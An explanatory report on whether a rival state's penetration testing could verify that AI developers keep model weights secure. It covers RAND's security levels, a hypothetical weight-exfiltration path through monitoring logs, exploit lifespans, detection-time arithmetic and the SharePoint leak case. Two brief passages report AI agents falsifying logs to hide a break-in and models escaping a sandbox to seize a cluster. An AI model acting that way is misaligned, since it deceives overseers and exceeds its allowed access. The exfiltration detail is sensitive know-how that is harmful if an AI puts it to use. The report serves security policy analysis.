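# Penetration testing by a rival state as a check on AI weight security

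## Why a promise to secure model weights would be tested by attack

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a real computer system to find out whether an unauthorised attacker could break in. The people or programs that carry out the attack are called the red team. Banks, software companies and government agencies routinely order such tests on their own systems. If rival states promised each other to protect their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft, one state could use a penetration test to check the other's promise, by trying to steal a model. No such arrangement appears to exist yet, so any account of it has to rely partly on analogies with software security and arms control.

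Suppose two rival states sign an agreement to secure model weights, and a year later one of them, the verifier, asks for proof that developers in the other, the host, are keeping their weights secure. (Under a mutual agreement each state would hold both roles, and the same argument would apply in each direction.) The host could send a file of security policies, invite inspectors, or let the verifier's own hackers try to get at a model. The last option would probably tell the verifier the most, and is certainly the one the host would like least.

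### What the promise protects

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights first. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes huge amounts of computing and data, and the weights are the product of that spending. The report cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief avoids the training cost and needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The models in this calculation are old, but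 theft is attractive because running a stolen model costs so much less than training one.

A stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

The verifier would care if a third party stole the host's model weights, partly because the harm would not stay in the host's country. Voice of America reports that in 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A criminal group with its own copy of a model that capable could use it to attack hospitals or banks in either state.

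The other reason is that theft would undermine the two states' other agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that states could monitor a model's use by keeping its weights inside a data centre and watching that data centre closely. This would not cover a stolen copy running elsewhere. Limits on training are similarly vulnerable. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a deal between only the United States and China would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Theft could shorten that to the time it takes to copy the weights.

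### How far developers are from the top of RAND's scale

"Secure" needs a measure, and the usual one in this field is RAND's scale of five security levels. Each level names the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they come.
- Level 3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber agencies.
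- Level 5: the same agencies when the target is a top priority.

For an agreement between great powers only the last two levels really count, since the thieves it has to stop include other governments.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. It also listed more modest, urgent steps, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Most of these steps were feasible within about a year, but the frontier developers had not fully carried them out.

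Later assessments are not much more optimistic. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich draw on interviews with and input from 21 experts to conclude that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. They point out that Chinese state-sponsored groups have remained undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. They also doubt that the problem will fix itself, because a private company does not bear the full cost that a breach imposes on others and is therefore likely to spend too little on security. This is a serious concern for a treaty, because companies have to keep the promise that the government makes.

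In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe the implementation of RAND's framework as still incomplete. The same year, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged the US defence department and intelligence agencies to settle on guidelines for protecting weights and to build a prototype in a government facility, which suggests that no proven design was already in use. All of this is expert judgement about the industry, not an assessment of any particular developer. Still, a host that promised level 5 for a commercial, internet-connected model would probably be promising something its developers cannot deliver.

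### Documents, inspections and attacks

The verifier has three kinds of evidence to choose from, and they differ in how much they depend on the host.

Documents such as security plans, access lists and audit reports are the easiest evidence to provide, and they reveal few secrets. But their reliability depends on the host's honesty and its knowledge of its own systems. Self-reporting by developers does not remove the need for outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

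Inspection lets the verifier's people examine machines, read settings and question staff on site. Scher and Thiergart think this physical access can often substitute for technical verification tools that are not ready yet. Inspectors catch missing controls, such as a lock that is in the plan but not on the door. They are weaker at finding faults in how controls work together, because they tend to check controls one at a time.

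In an attack test, the testers try to reach the weights rather than check whether each control is present. Suppose a developer's weights fill 2 terabytes and three rules protect them. Only 12 named engineers may open the weight store. No account may send more than 50 gigabytes a day out of the company's network. Monitoring software records what happens on every server and sends the records to an outside security firm. The documents describe all three rules accurately, and inspectors who try them out find that they work. The store refuses a thirteenth engineer, the network blocks a 60-gigabyte transfer, and the records arrive at the firm.

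The red team starts from the weights and looks for what else can read them. It finds that an automated program tests every new version of the model, so the program has its own account with access to the store. Any of 400 programmers can submit a task to it. The red team tricks one of them into revealing a password, then submits a task that reads the weights and writes them, piece by piece, into the monitoring records. These records leave the network at 40 gigabytes a day, which is within the limit, and go to a firm whose servers are much easier to break into. After 50 days the whole model is outside the network, even though every security rule has been enforced throughout.

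Security specialists would call this chain of steps an access path. The test also yields a number that no document contains, the detection time, which is how long the defenders take to notice. Fifty days is a long time, and perhaps someone would have wondered why the records had grown. (A real red team would move a dummy file of the same size, or stop at the point where it could have moved the weights.)

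A good inspector with a complete map of which accounts can reach what could probably have found the same path. But owners of large systems seldom have a complete map, and the forgotten test account is the sort of thing that gets left off. The red team tests the system as it is, including the parts that nobody wrote down. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the system is secure.

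Something close to such a test has happened by accident. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The incident shows that a serious developer relied on a barrier that failed under attack, though nobody had authorised it as a penetration test and it does not show that a thief could have reached OpenAI's weights.

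### Who attacks AI developers today

Authorised attacks on AI developers are nothing new in themselves. Like other large technology companies, developers have security staff who attack the company's own systems, and they hire outside firms to do the same with fresh eyes. In both cases the customer is the company. It sets the limits of the test and normally keeps the findings to itself. (News about AI also uses "red-teaming" for attempts to coax harmful answers out of a model, which is a separate activity with a different target.)

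RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures included outside red-teaming that "reasonably simulates relevant threat actors". This is hard to do, because a hired firm typically has a few weeks and a contract that forbids bribery and burglary. An intelligence service that wants a model can spend years on it and recruit one of the developer's engineers.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises led by the US government, in which teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure while private firms try to poison frontier models by planting harmful behaviour through the training data. The testers' skills would be closer to a state attacker's, and some of the testers would work for a state. But it would be the developers' own state, which has good reason to want the weaknesses fixed, so companies could share them with it. Companies could not assume that a rival state wanted the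 same.

American developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Companies that signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The auditors are to examine the safety of the models, not whether someone could break in and copy them.

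### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the obvious pair of states for such an agreement, and they began to talk in the autumn of 2026. At a summit in Washington in September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match apart from the name of the technology. The experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents and nothing like a comprehensive agreement. It is unclear whether theft would count as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident", and a stolen model is the first possibility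 he mentions.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

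Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want more research and testing before anyone decides which ones both governments could accept. The claim that no outsider can copy a set of weights is very concrete, and an attack is the natural way to check it.

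The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, is much more ambitious. It would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. States would enforce the limit by tracking chips through the supply chain, relying on whistleblowers, carrying out challenge inspections (visits that the host cannot easily refuse) and at first giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. These methods are meant to catch forbidden training, and counting chips does not show whether a thief could copy an existing model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information, a problem that applies directly to attack tests. IFP recommends both guidelines for weight security and using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures,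 but as separate items. A promise to a rival about weight security would need to combine the two, and no published agreement between states appears to give one the right to attack the other's systems to check.

The most convincing evidence that the host's weights are safe would come from letting the verifier try to steal them. But a verifier that learns how close it can get to the weights also learns how to steal or sabotage them, and it learns more from a more thorough test.

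## What a penetration test teaches the testers

At the end of a test, the red team reports the weaknesses it found and how to fix them. Its members know much more than they write down, because they have spent weeks or months working out how the target's computers, staff and suppliers fit together. A company that hires a security firm relies on a contract to keep that knowledge from spreading, but a host whose testers work for a rival state has to assume that the rival keeps all of it.

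No AI developer seems to have published an account of a penetration test on its weight store. The closest accounts are probably two detailed write-ups by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. One describes a 2023 test in which CISA's red team attacked a large federal agency without warning, imitated a foreign state's hackers for about five months, and then worked with the defenders for three more. The other, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, covers a test of about three months on an infrastructure operator that had asked for it. In both cases the testers were on the target's side, but they learned the kinds of things a hostile team would learn.

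### One test from start to finish

In the earlier example of an imaginary developer whose 2-terabyte model leaked through its monitoring records, the red team could have worked for a rival state.

A test starts with scoping, when the two sides agree on what the team may attack, when, and what it must leave alone. The team therefore learns which systems hold the weights before the attack begins. It can probably also guess which systems worry the host most, since the host will try to exclude them. At the infrastructure operator, a few insiders who knew about the exercise gave CISA's team the network address ranges that contained the sensitive systems, which a thief would have had to find without help. The host can withhold such information, but the team will then spend part of a short test finding it.

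The next stage is reconnaissance, the study of the target from outside. Most of the information is public, including staff names, job titles, suppliers and the software on the company's internet-facing servers. During the test, the testers learn which of it is accurate and useful. Both CISA teams picked people whose jobs involved dealing with outsiders and guessed their email addresses from the target's naming pattern. At the infrastructure operator, the team wrote to 13 people and one of them ran the malicious files. A team that did the same to an AI developer would learn the names of a few employees who trust strangers.

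Breaking in gives the team its first exploits, which are working methods, often code, for using a flaw to gain access. The team got into the federal agency twice, through a web server that lacked a patch for a known flaw and through an employee who fell for a fake email. Its email attack on the infrastructure operator failed because a security control the team had not known about blocked both files. This was also useful, because the team could now look for a way in that avoided the control.

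Once inside, the team moves from machine to machine and maps which accounts give access to which systems. At the agency, it found a password file that a former employee had left behind. Two powerful accounts in the file had kept the same passwords for more than eight years, and the team used them to take control of the whole Windows network. It then used a password from one partner organisation to break into another. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely cover such paths between organisations, partly for legal reasons. An AI developer's partners might include a cloud company or a chip supplier, and the test would reveal their weaknesses to the rival state, possibly without their agreement.

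A team that reaches the weights learns how well the last layer of security protects them. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. In the hypothetical case, the team finds the forgotten test account that can read the store and sees that the files total 2 terabytes. Developers commonly use two bytes for each parameter, so that size suggests the model has about a trillion parameters, a figure that many companies keep secret.

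Trying to remove a dummy file shows which route out works, how much data can leave in a day without anyone questioning it, and how long it takes before someone does. CISA's team learned part of this by accident, when a bug in one of its tools caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon and the target agency's monitoring did not flag it. SecurityWeek reports that the agency's security centre had not noticed the break-in by the time CISA disclosed it, five months after the start.

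The host faces an awkward choice over the final report, because discussing the flaws with the testers would help it more than a bare list but would also reveal more. At the agency, the team met regularly with senior and technical staff for three months, worked out why the detection tools had missed particular techniques, and proposed better detection methods. These meetings were probably the most valuable part of the test for the agency. A rival's team in the same meetings would learn how the defenders think, and would know the new detection methods because it had suggested them.

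### What the team takes home

The knowledge falls into four kinds, and they go out of date at very different speeds.

| What the testers learn | Example from the imaginary test | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Code that uses a flaw in a program the developer runs | A patch, often within weeks of the report |
| Access paths | A programmer's password, the test account, the weight store, the monitoring records | Closing one link breaks the path, but the other links can serve a new one until someone redesigns the system |
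| Detection and response times | 50 days passed and nobody had noticed | Better monitoring or more staff, which may take months |
| People and routines | Who opens emails from strangers, who works nights, which firms service the building | Staff turnover, new contracts or a move, often after years |

Access paths are harder to close than they look. The developer would presumably respond to the report by removing the test account's right to read the weights, which would close this path. But the rival would still know about the automated system, the daily flow of monitoring records and the badly protected firm that receives them. If another program gained access to the weights the next year, most of a new path would already be in place.

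### How long an exploit lasts

The periods in the table are rough judgements, except those for exploits, because researchers have measured how long exploits and the flaws behind them survive.

For years the standard figures came from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. The data covered 2002 to 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group discovered the flaw. About a quarter died within a year and a half, and another quarter survived more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the collection in a year. At that rate, a verifier that found 20 unknown flaws during a test and kept quiet about them could expect about 19 to still be secret a year later. The verifier could also use a flaw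 quickly, since the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, used 233 publicly known flaws from 2014 to 2022. It estimated each flaw's lifetime from the last major software update before discovery to the release of a patch. The average was 1,115 days, about three years, for the software that runs business networks. The two averages are not really comparable because public records contain only the flaws that somebody caught, while more than half of the private collection was still unknown to the public.

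The same study estimated that keeping at least five working cyber weapons in stock, replacing exploits as they expire, would cost the Marine Corps $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. That budget covers much more than finding flaws, but it suggests why an intelligence service would welcome new flaws from a treaty test.

AI has since changed this, most clearly by making rediscovery more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, who says that reports to the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026. Most of the reports were correct, and different people were now finding the same bug every day, which Tarreau says had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained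 in May of "enormous duplication", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

The Linux kernel's maintainers have turned this experience into a rule. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI help to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to report such flaws at once, often on the same day. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimates that people report maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a free program for sharing files over a network, more than once.

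That third and the 5.7% measure different things, so they don't show that rediscovery has become six times as common. Bagnall counts duplicates among bugs that people report, whereas Ablon and Bogart counted how much of a secret collection became public. Many people are also now running similar AI models over the same public code, so they find the same bugs. Outsiders can't do this with programs a developer writes for its own use, because they have no copy to search. AI has probably shortened the life of exploits in shared software a great deal. It may have had little effect on exploits that depend on the host's private code or on mistakes in how the host set up its network, and an attack test is especially good at finding these.

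Rediscovery also ends an exploit only if someone fixes the flaw. In Project Glasswing, organisations use a model from the AI developer Anthropic to search software for flaws, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them (The Next Web, *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*). Attackers do not appear to have used most of the newly found flaws either. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them.

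Attackers who do want a particular flaw can now move very quickly. The security firm Forescout tested 50 AI models in 2026 and found that half could build working exploits on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). A year earlier 93% had failed at exploit development. The average time between a patch and the first attack was 63 days in 2018, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* recalls. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts it at about minus seven days, which means that attacks typically begin a week before the patch exists. (VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw becomes public and gets a median of 80 days, so these figures depend a lot on the method.)

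A flaw found in a treaty test matters to both states, because they probably run much of the same software. If the host reports the flaw to the software's maker and the maker issues a fix, attackers can work backwards from the patch to an exploit, which Bagnall notes is easier with language models. Everyone who is slow to install the fix then becomes an easier target, including organisations in the verifier's country.

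A host should probably worry less about the exploits a tester records than it would have in 2017, because exploits now stop working sooner and a capable rival could build others. A rival would find it harder to learn how long the host takes to detect an intrusion.

### Detection time and the size of the file

Weights are unusual loot. As the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out, a spy can memorise an idea or pass it on in conversation, but nobody can do that with a file of several terabytes. Someone has to move it, and that takes time unless the thief can carry out a disk. For theft over a network, a simple product sets the limit:

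*largest amount a thief can take = time before discovery × data sent out per day*

Suppose that the developer's next model fills 5 terabytes and that a thief can send out 50 gigabytes a day without attracting attention. Copying the whole model would take 100 days. Kutscher's figures from the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, give an estimate of detection times. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days.

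- With 14 days, the thief gets 700 gigabytes, or 14% of the file, which is probably useless by itself.
- With 122 days, the limit is 6.1 terabytes, so the thief has the whole model and 22 days to spare.

By the same calculation, a thief would have to send about 360 gigabytes a day to finish in 14 days, which a competent defender ought to notice. Over 122 days, about 41 gigabytes a day would be enough. Mandiant also found that intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, and over that period the thief would need to send only 12.5 gigabytes a day. That is not much more than the 8 gigabytes that CISA's bug produced in one afternoon without anyone noticing.

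The product is an upper limit, and a real thief may copy much less because some of the time goes to reaching the weights. CISA's team needed about two weeks after entry to take over a server that controlled the infrastructure operator's Windows network. At that pace, a thief with 14 days might not have started copying.

A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can also save time by storing each number less precisely. A file a quarter of the size would take 25 days to copy instead of 100. Defenders may also take weeks to stop an intruder after noticing one. After CISA warned the infrastructure operator's defenders about the way in, they took another week to declare an incident and several more weeks to close off most of the team's access. A host should therefore count the time until the copying stops, which may be much longer than the time until somebody gets suspicious.

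Without a test, a thief has to guess how fast to send the weights out. Sending them slowly leaves more days in which something can go wrong, and sending them fast may set off an alarm. A test on the real system measures how fast data can leave without setting off an alarm and how long an intruder can go unnoticed. It also shows what kind of activity gets attention. For example, the infrastructure operator caught part of the intrusion because someone was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long. This information would be much harder for a rival to buy than an exploit, which brokers sell.

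A single test does not settle a host's detection time for good. The defenders may have been lucky or short-staffed, and a host that learns detection took 50 days will presumably buy better monitoring. Still, improvement across the industry looks slow. Mandiant's overall median detection time rose from 11 days to 14 between 2024 and 2025, though Kutscher attributes this to more skilled attackers rather than worse defenders.

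Hard limits hold up better than monitoring once a rival knows about them. If the network physically cannot send more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who knows the limit and has 122 days still gets only about a quarter of the 5-terabyte file. Knowing which alarms exist, however, helps a thief avoid them.

### What remains after the repairs

Even if the host fixes every flaw in the report within a month, the rival still knows which approaches failed. CISA's team at the infrastructure operator never found a path to the network that ran the physical equipment, despite having access to much of the rest. At the agency, a system for managing accounts blocked several common tricks with stolen credentials, and the team got around it partly through accounts that nobody had enrolled in it. The host would list these blocked attempts as successes for its defenses, but a later attacker who knows about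 them can skip weeks of the failed attempts that often give attackers away.

The rival has also watched the host make repairs. CISA's team told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched web server promptly after getting in. The agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch, and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. In the meantime somebody published code for attacking the flaw, and an unknown third party exploited it. The infrastructure operator's security staff had reported the flaw in its web server before CISA arrived, but the leadership had given it low priority. When the next serious flaw in common software becomes public, a rival with this sort of knowledge can estimate how many days the host will leave it open. That estimate is useful more often as people find new flaws faster.

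People and buildings change more slowly than software. A company can reset every password in a day after a test, but it will not replace its night shift, its cooling contractor or the layout of its data centre. The agency's server administrators had usernames that followed a pattern and revealed their level of access, and changing even those would be tedious in a large organisation. Supplier lists are sensitive too, because attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation.

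Testers also sometimes leave things behind. CISA's team got into the infrastructure operator through a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it send commands to a server. The operator's defenders did not know about it, and its staff believed it was probably left over from an earlier programme that had invited outsiders to look for flaws. If well-meaning testers can forget a web shell, a host could not easily tell whether a rival's team had forgotten one or planted it. To be sure that nothing remained, the host would have to rebuild the affected machines from scratch. The rival would still know about the site, its staff and its suppliers, and few developers would pay to replace all of these after every test.

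## What a rival state would do with the findings

A hired red team has a strong incentive to report the flaws it finds, because the customer is paying for that information. A team from a rival state works for a government that may want the model for itself, and that government decides what goes into the report. The host has no direct way to check whether the report is complete, since a deliberately omitted flaw looks the same as one the team missed.

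### Report the flaw, keep it or report a smaller one

Suppose the verifier's own team had found the path through the imaginary developer's monitoring records. The verifier could report the whole path, and the developer would close it. The verifier could also say nothing and save the path for later, or report something smaller, such as a programmer giving away a password.

The verifier's best way to cheat is probably to report only that it tricked one programmer into giving up a password. The developer would reset the password and train its staff, and the verifier would look honest, but anyone who could trick another of the 400 programmers could still use the same path. An empty report would be more suspicious, because a competent team nearly always finds something.

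A verifier that only wanted the weights to be safe would have no reason to do any of this. In an agreement between great powers, however, the verifier is also one of the likeliest thieves. Roughly, keeping a flaw pays when

*chance the flaw still works × value of the weights*

is greater than

*chance a third party uses it × harm to the verifier + chance the host finds out × cost of getting caught*.

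Suppose the weights are worth 100 units to the verifier, and an unreported flaw has a 40% chance of still working when the verifier wants to use it. Keeping the flaw secret is then worth 40. If there is a 10% chance that criminals steal the model through the same flaw, and the verifier would lose 150 if they did, the expected loss is 15. A 10% chance that the host discovers the deception, with a loss of 100, adds another 10. The expected gain of 40 exceeds the expected loss of 25, so the verifier should stay silent. But if the chance of criminal theft rises to 25%, the expected loss rises to 47.5 and the verifier should report the flaw. These values are invented, and no one seems to have published real ones, but the calculation shows which facts matter.

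A self-interested verifier would tend to report flaws in shared software, such as the Linux kernel, and keep quiet about flaws in the host's private systems, such as a forgotten account. Third parties are much more likely to find the shared flaws, and patching those would also protect the verifier's own servers, whereas fixing the private flaws would protect only the host. But the private flaws are the ones the host most needs a penetration test to find.

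The host can try to catch a dishonest verifier by comparing its records of the test with the final report. If the verifier's team logged in as the test account, listed the files in the weight store and mentioned neither, the host should ask why. But the team could say it had not understood what it saw, and the host could hardly prove otherwise. The host could also plant a few flaws and see which ones the report includes. But a verifier that suspected a trap would report anything that looked planted and withhold the rest.

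Reciprocity also encourages honesty, because each state tests the other's sites. A state that wants to learn all of its own weaknesses has a reason to report all of its rival's. This works when the tests are repeated and each side can tell whether the other has withheld flaws, which is hard here. A state that merely suspects its rival of withholding flaws may start to do the same.

### Attacking shows the host how the verifier attacks

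Information also leaks the other way. The host owns the machines, so it can record every file and connection the testers use.

An intelligence service that used its normal tools in a treaty test would help the host spot its operations far outside the AI industry. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes attacks on SharePoint, a program that organisations use to share documents. Microsoft matched the attackers' methods with earlier activity by the same groups, then published the fingerprints of their files and the network addresses they used so that other organisations could search for them. The host could compile a similar list from what it saw during the test.

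An exploit loses much of its value once the target has seen it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report on China's handling of software flaws, compares flaws to raspberries because they spoil quickly. Replacing exploits is expensive, as Tierney and colleagues found for the US Marine Corps, so few agencies would want to use up a good one to help a rival improve its defences.

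The verifier has good reason to withhold its best methods and attack with publicly known flaws and tools that anyone can buy. A host that withstands such an attack can probably stop criminals, but the result is weaker evidence that it can stop the verifier.

A verifier that holds back a secret exploit can sometimes still find out whether it would have worked. If the team sees that the host runs a particular version of a web server, the verifier can try the exploit on its own copy of that software. If the exploit works, the verifier knows it could have got in, while the host receives a clean report. This doesn't work for software the host wrote itself, because the verifier has no copy to test.

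Starting the testers inside the network with an ordinary employee's account, which security firms call an assumed breach, solves part of the problem. The verifier doesn't have to use up an exploit on getting in, and can go straight to testing the defences around the weights. But the test doesn't measure how hard it is to get in, and the verifier may still avoid using its best methods in the last few steps.

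### What the law requires of the testers

Even a team that wanted to be honest with the host would have obligations at home, and China's are stricter. Regulations that took effect in September 2021 require companies doing business in China to report flaws in their own software, and in software they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. The rules also forbid researchers to publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

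According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The intelligence service also runs its own database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso think it "almost certainly" evaluates these for offensive use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further, stating that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government. Both are American accounts of a rival's secret agencies, so they deserve some caution, but the reporting rule itself is public.

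If a Chinese team found a flaw in commercial software at an American developer on a Monday, the ministry might have to be told by Wednesday, weeks before the host saw a final report. It is less clear whether the team could tell the host. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the rule as prohibiting disclosure to foreign entities, but Cary and Del Rosso describe room for coordination with a product's owner. The rule covers flaws in products, so it might not apply to a badly configured account. But a 2017 law also requires Chinese companies to cooperate with national intelligence work, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

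The United States has no equivalent duty for private researchers, who report flaws to companies voluntarily. For flaws that the government itself holds, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the benefit of getting a flaw fixed against its value for intelligence or military use. The process generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future, but the government can still keep a flaw secret.

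Outsiders cannot tell how often the US government discloses the software flaws it knows about. In fiscal year 2023 it disclosed 39 to software makers or the public, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were submitted that year, and ten were reconsidered from earlier years, so the government had presumably kept those ten secret for a while. The number that software makers later patched is unknown. The number reviewed and the number that agencies excluded from review go to Congress in a classified report, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, so the 39 could be nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction.

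Neither system was designed for treaty tests. An agreement could require both states to exempt their testers and to send every finding only to the host. The host would have to trust a foreign intelligence service to obey the exemption in secret, which is much the same kind of trust the test was supposed to replace.

### Microsoft's partners and the SharePoint attacks

The best-documented recent case of a suspected leak began at Pwn2Own, a contest where hackers win money for breaking into products and the makers get a chance to fix the flaws. In May 2025 a researcher from the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a telecoms company run by Vietnam's military, demonstrated an exploit for SharePoint there. The prize was $100,000, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025).

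Microsoft then told its security partners. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, or MAPP, gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers as soon as a patch comes out. At least a dozen of the members were Chinese. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* gives the dates of the notices, which come from Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro. Put beside Microsoft's own account, they look bad:

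| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | First notice to partners |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice, and the earliest exploitation attempts that Microsoft has identified |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which turn out to be incomplete |
| About 18 July | Security firms begin to notice the attacks |
| 21 July | Microsoft releases the final fixes |

Microsoft named two Chinese state groups among the attackers, along with a third that it believes, with moderate confidence, works from China. The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*.

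The attackers started a day before the patch came out, so they cannot have worked out the flaw by studying the patch. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Childs as saying, "A leak happened here somewhere." The partners had the details, but so did Microsoft, the researcher and Childs's own organisation, which ran the contest. Somebody else could also have found the flaw independently. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked it but published no finding, and spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause". The Chinese embassy in Washington did not directly deny a leak. It said that it was not familiar with the details and called cybersecurity a common challenge for all countries.

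Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme in July, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported on 20 August. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, instead of working demonstration code. FDD reads too much into the change in arguing that it "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes the notices to its hackers. A company can cut off a risky partner without proof that the partner did anything, and Microsoft based the restriction on the legal duty to report, which applies to honest partners too.

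Microsoft had suspected Chinese members of its vulnerability-sharing program before. In 2012 it accused one, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. In 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. Every member had signed a contract not to take part in attacks.

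A treaty host would be in a weaker position than Microsoft, which knew about the flaw first and could choose how much to tell its partners. A red team that finds a flaw itself already has the demonstration code, because it wrote it.

### The iPhone exploit from the Tianfu Cup

Chinese hackers used to do well at Pwn2Own. Threatpost reports that in 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, complained that flaws shown abroad could "no longer be used" once public, and said that the hackers and their knowledge should stay in China. The police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign contests, and China set up its own, the Tianfu Cup.

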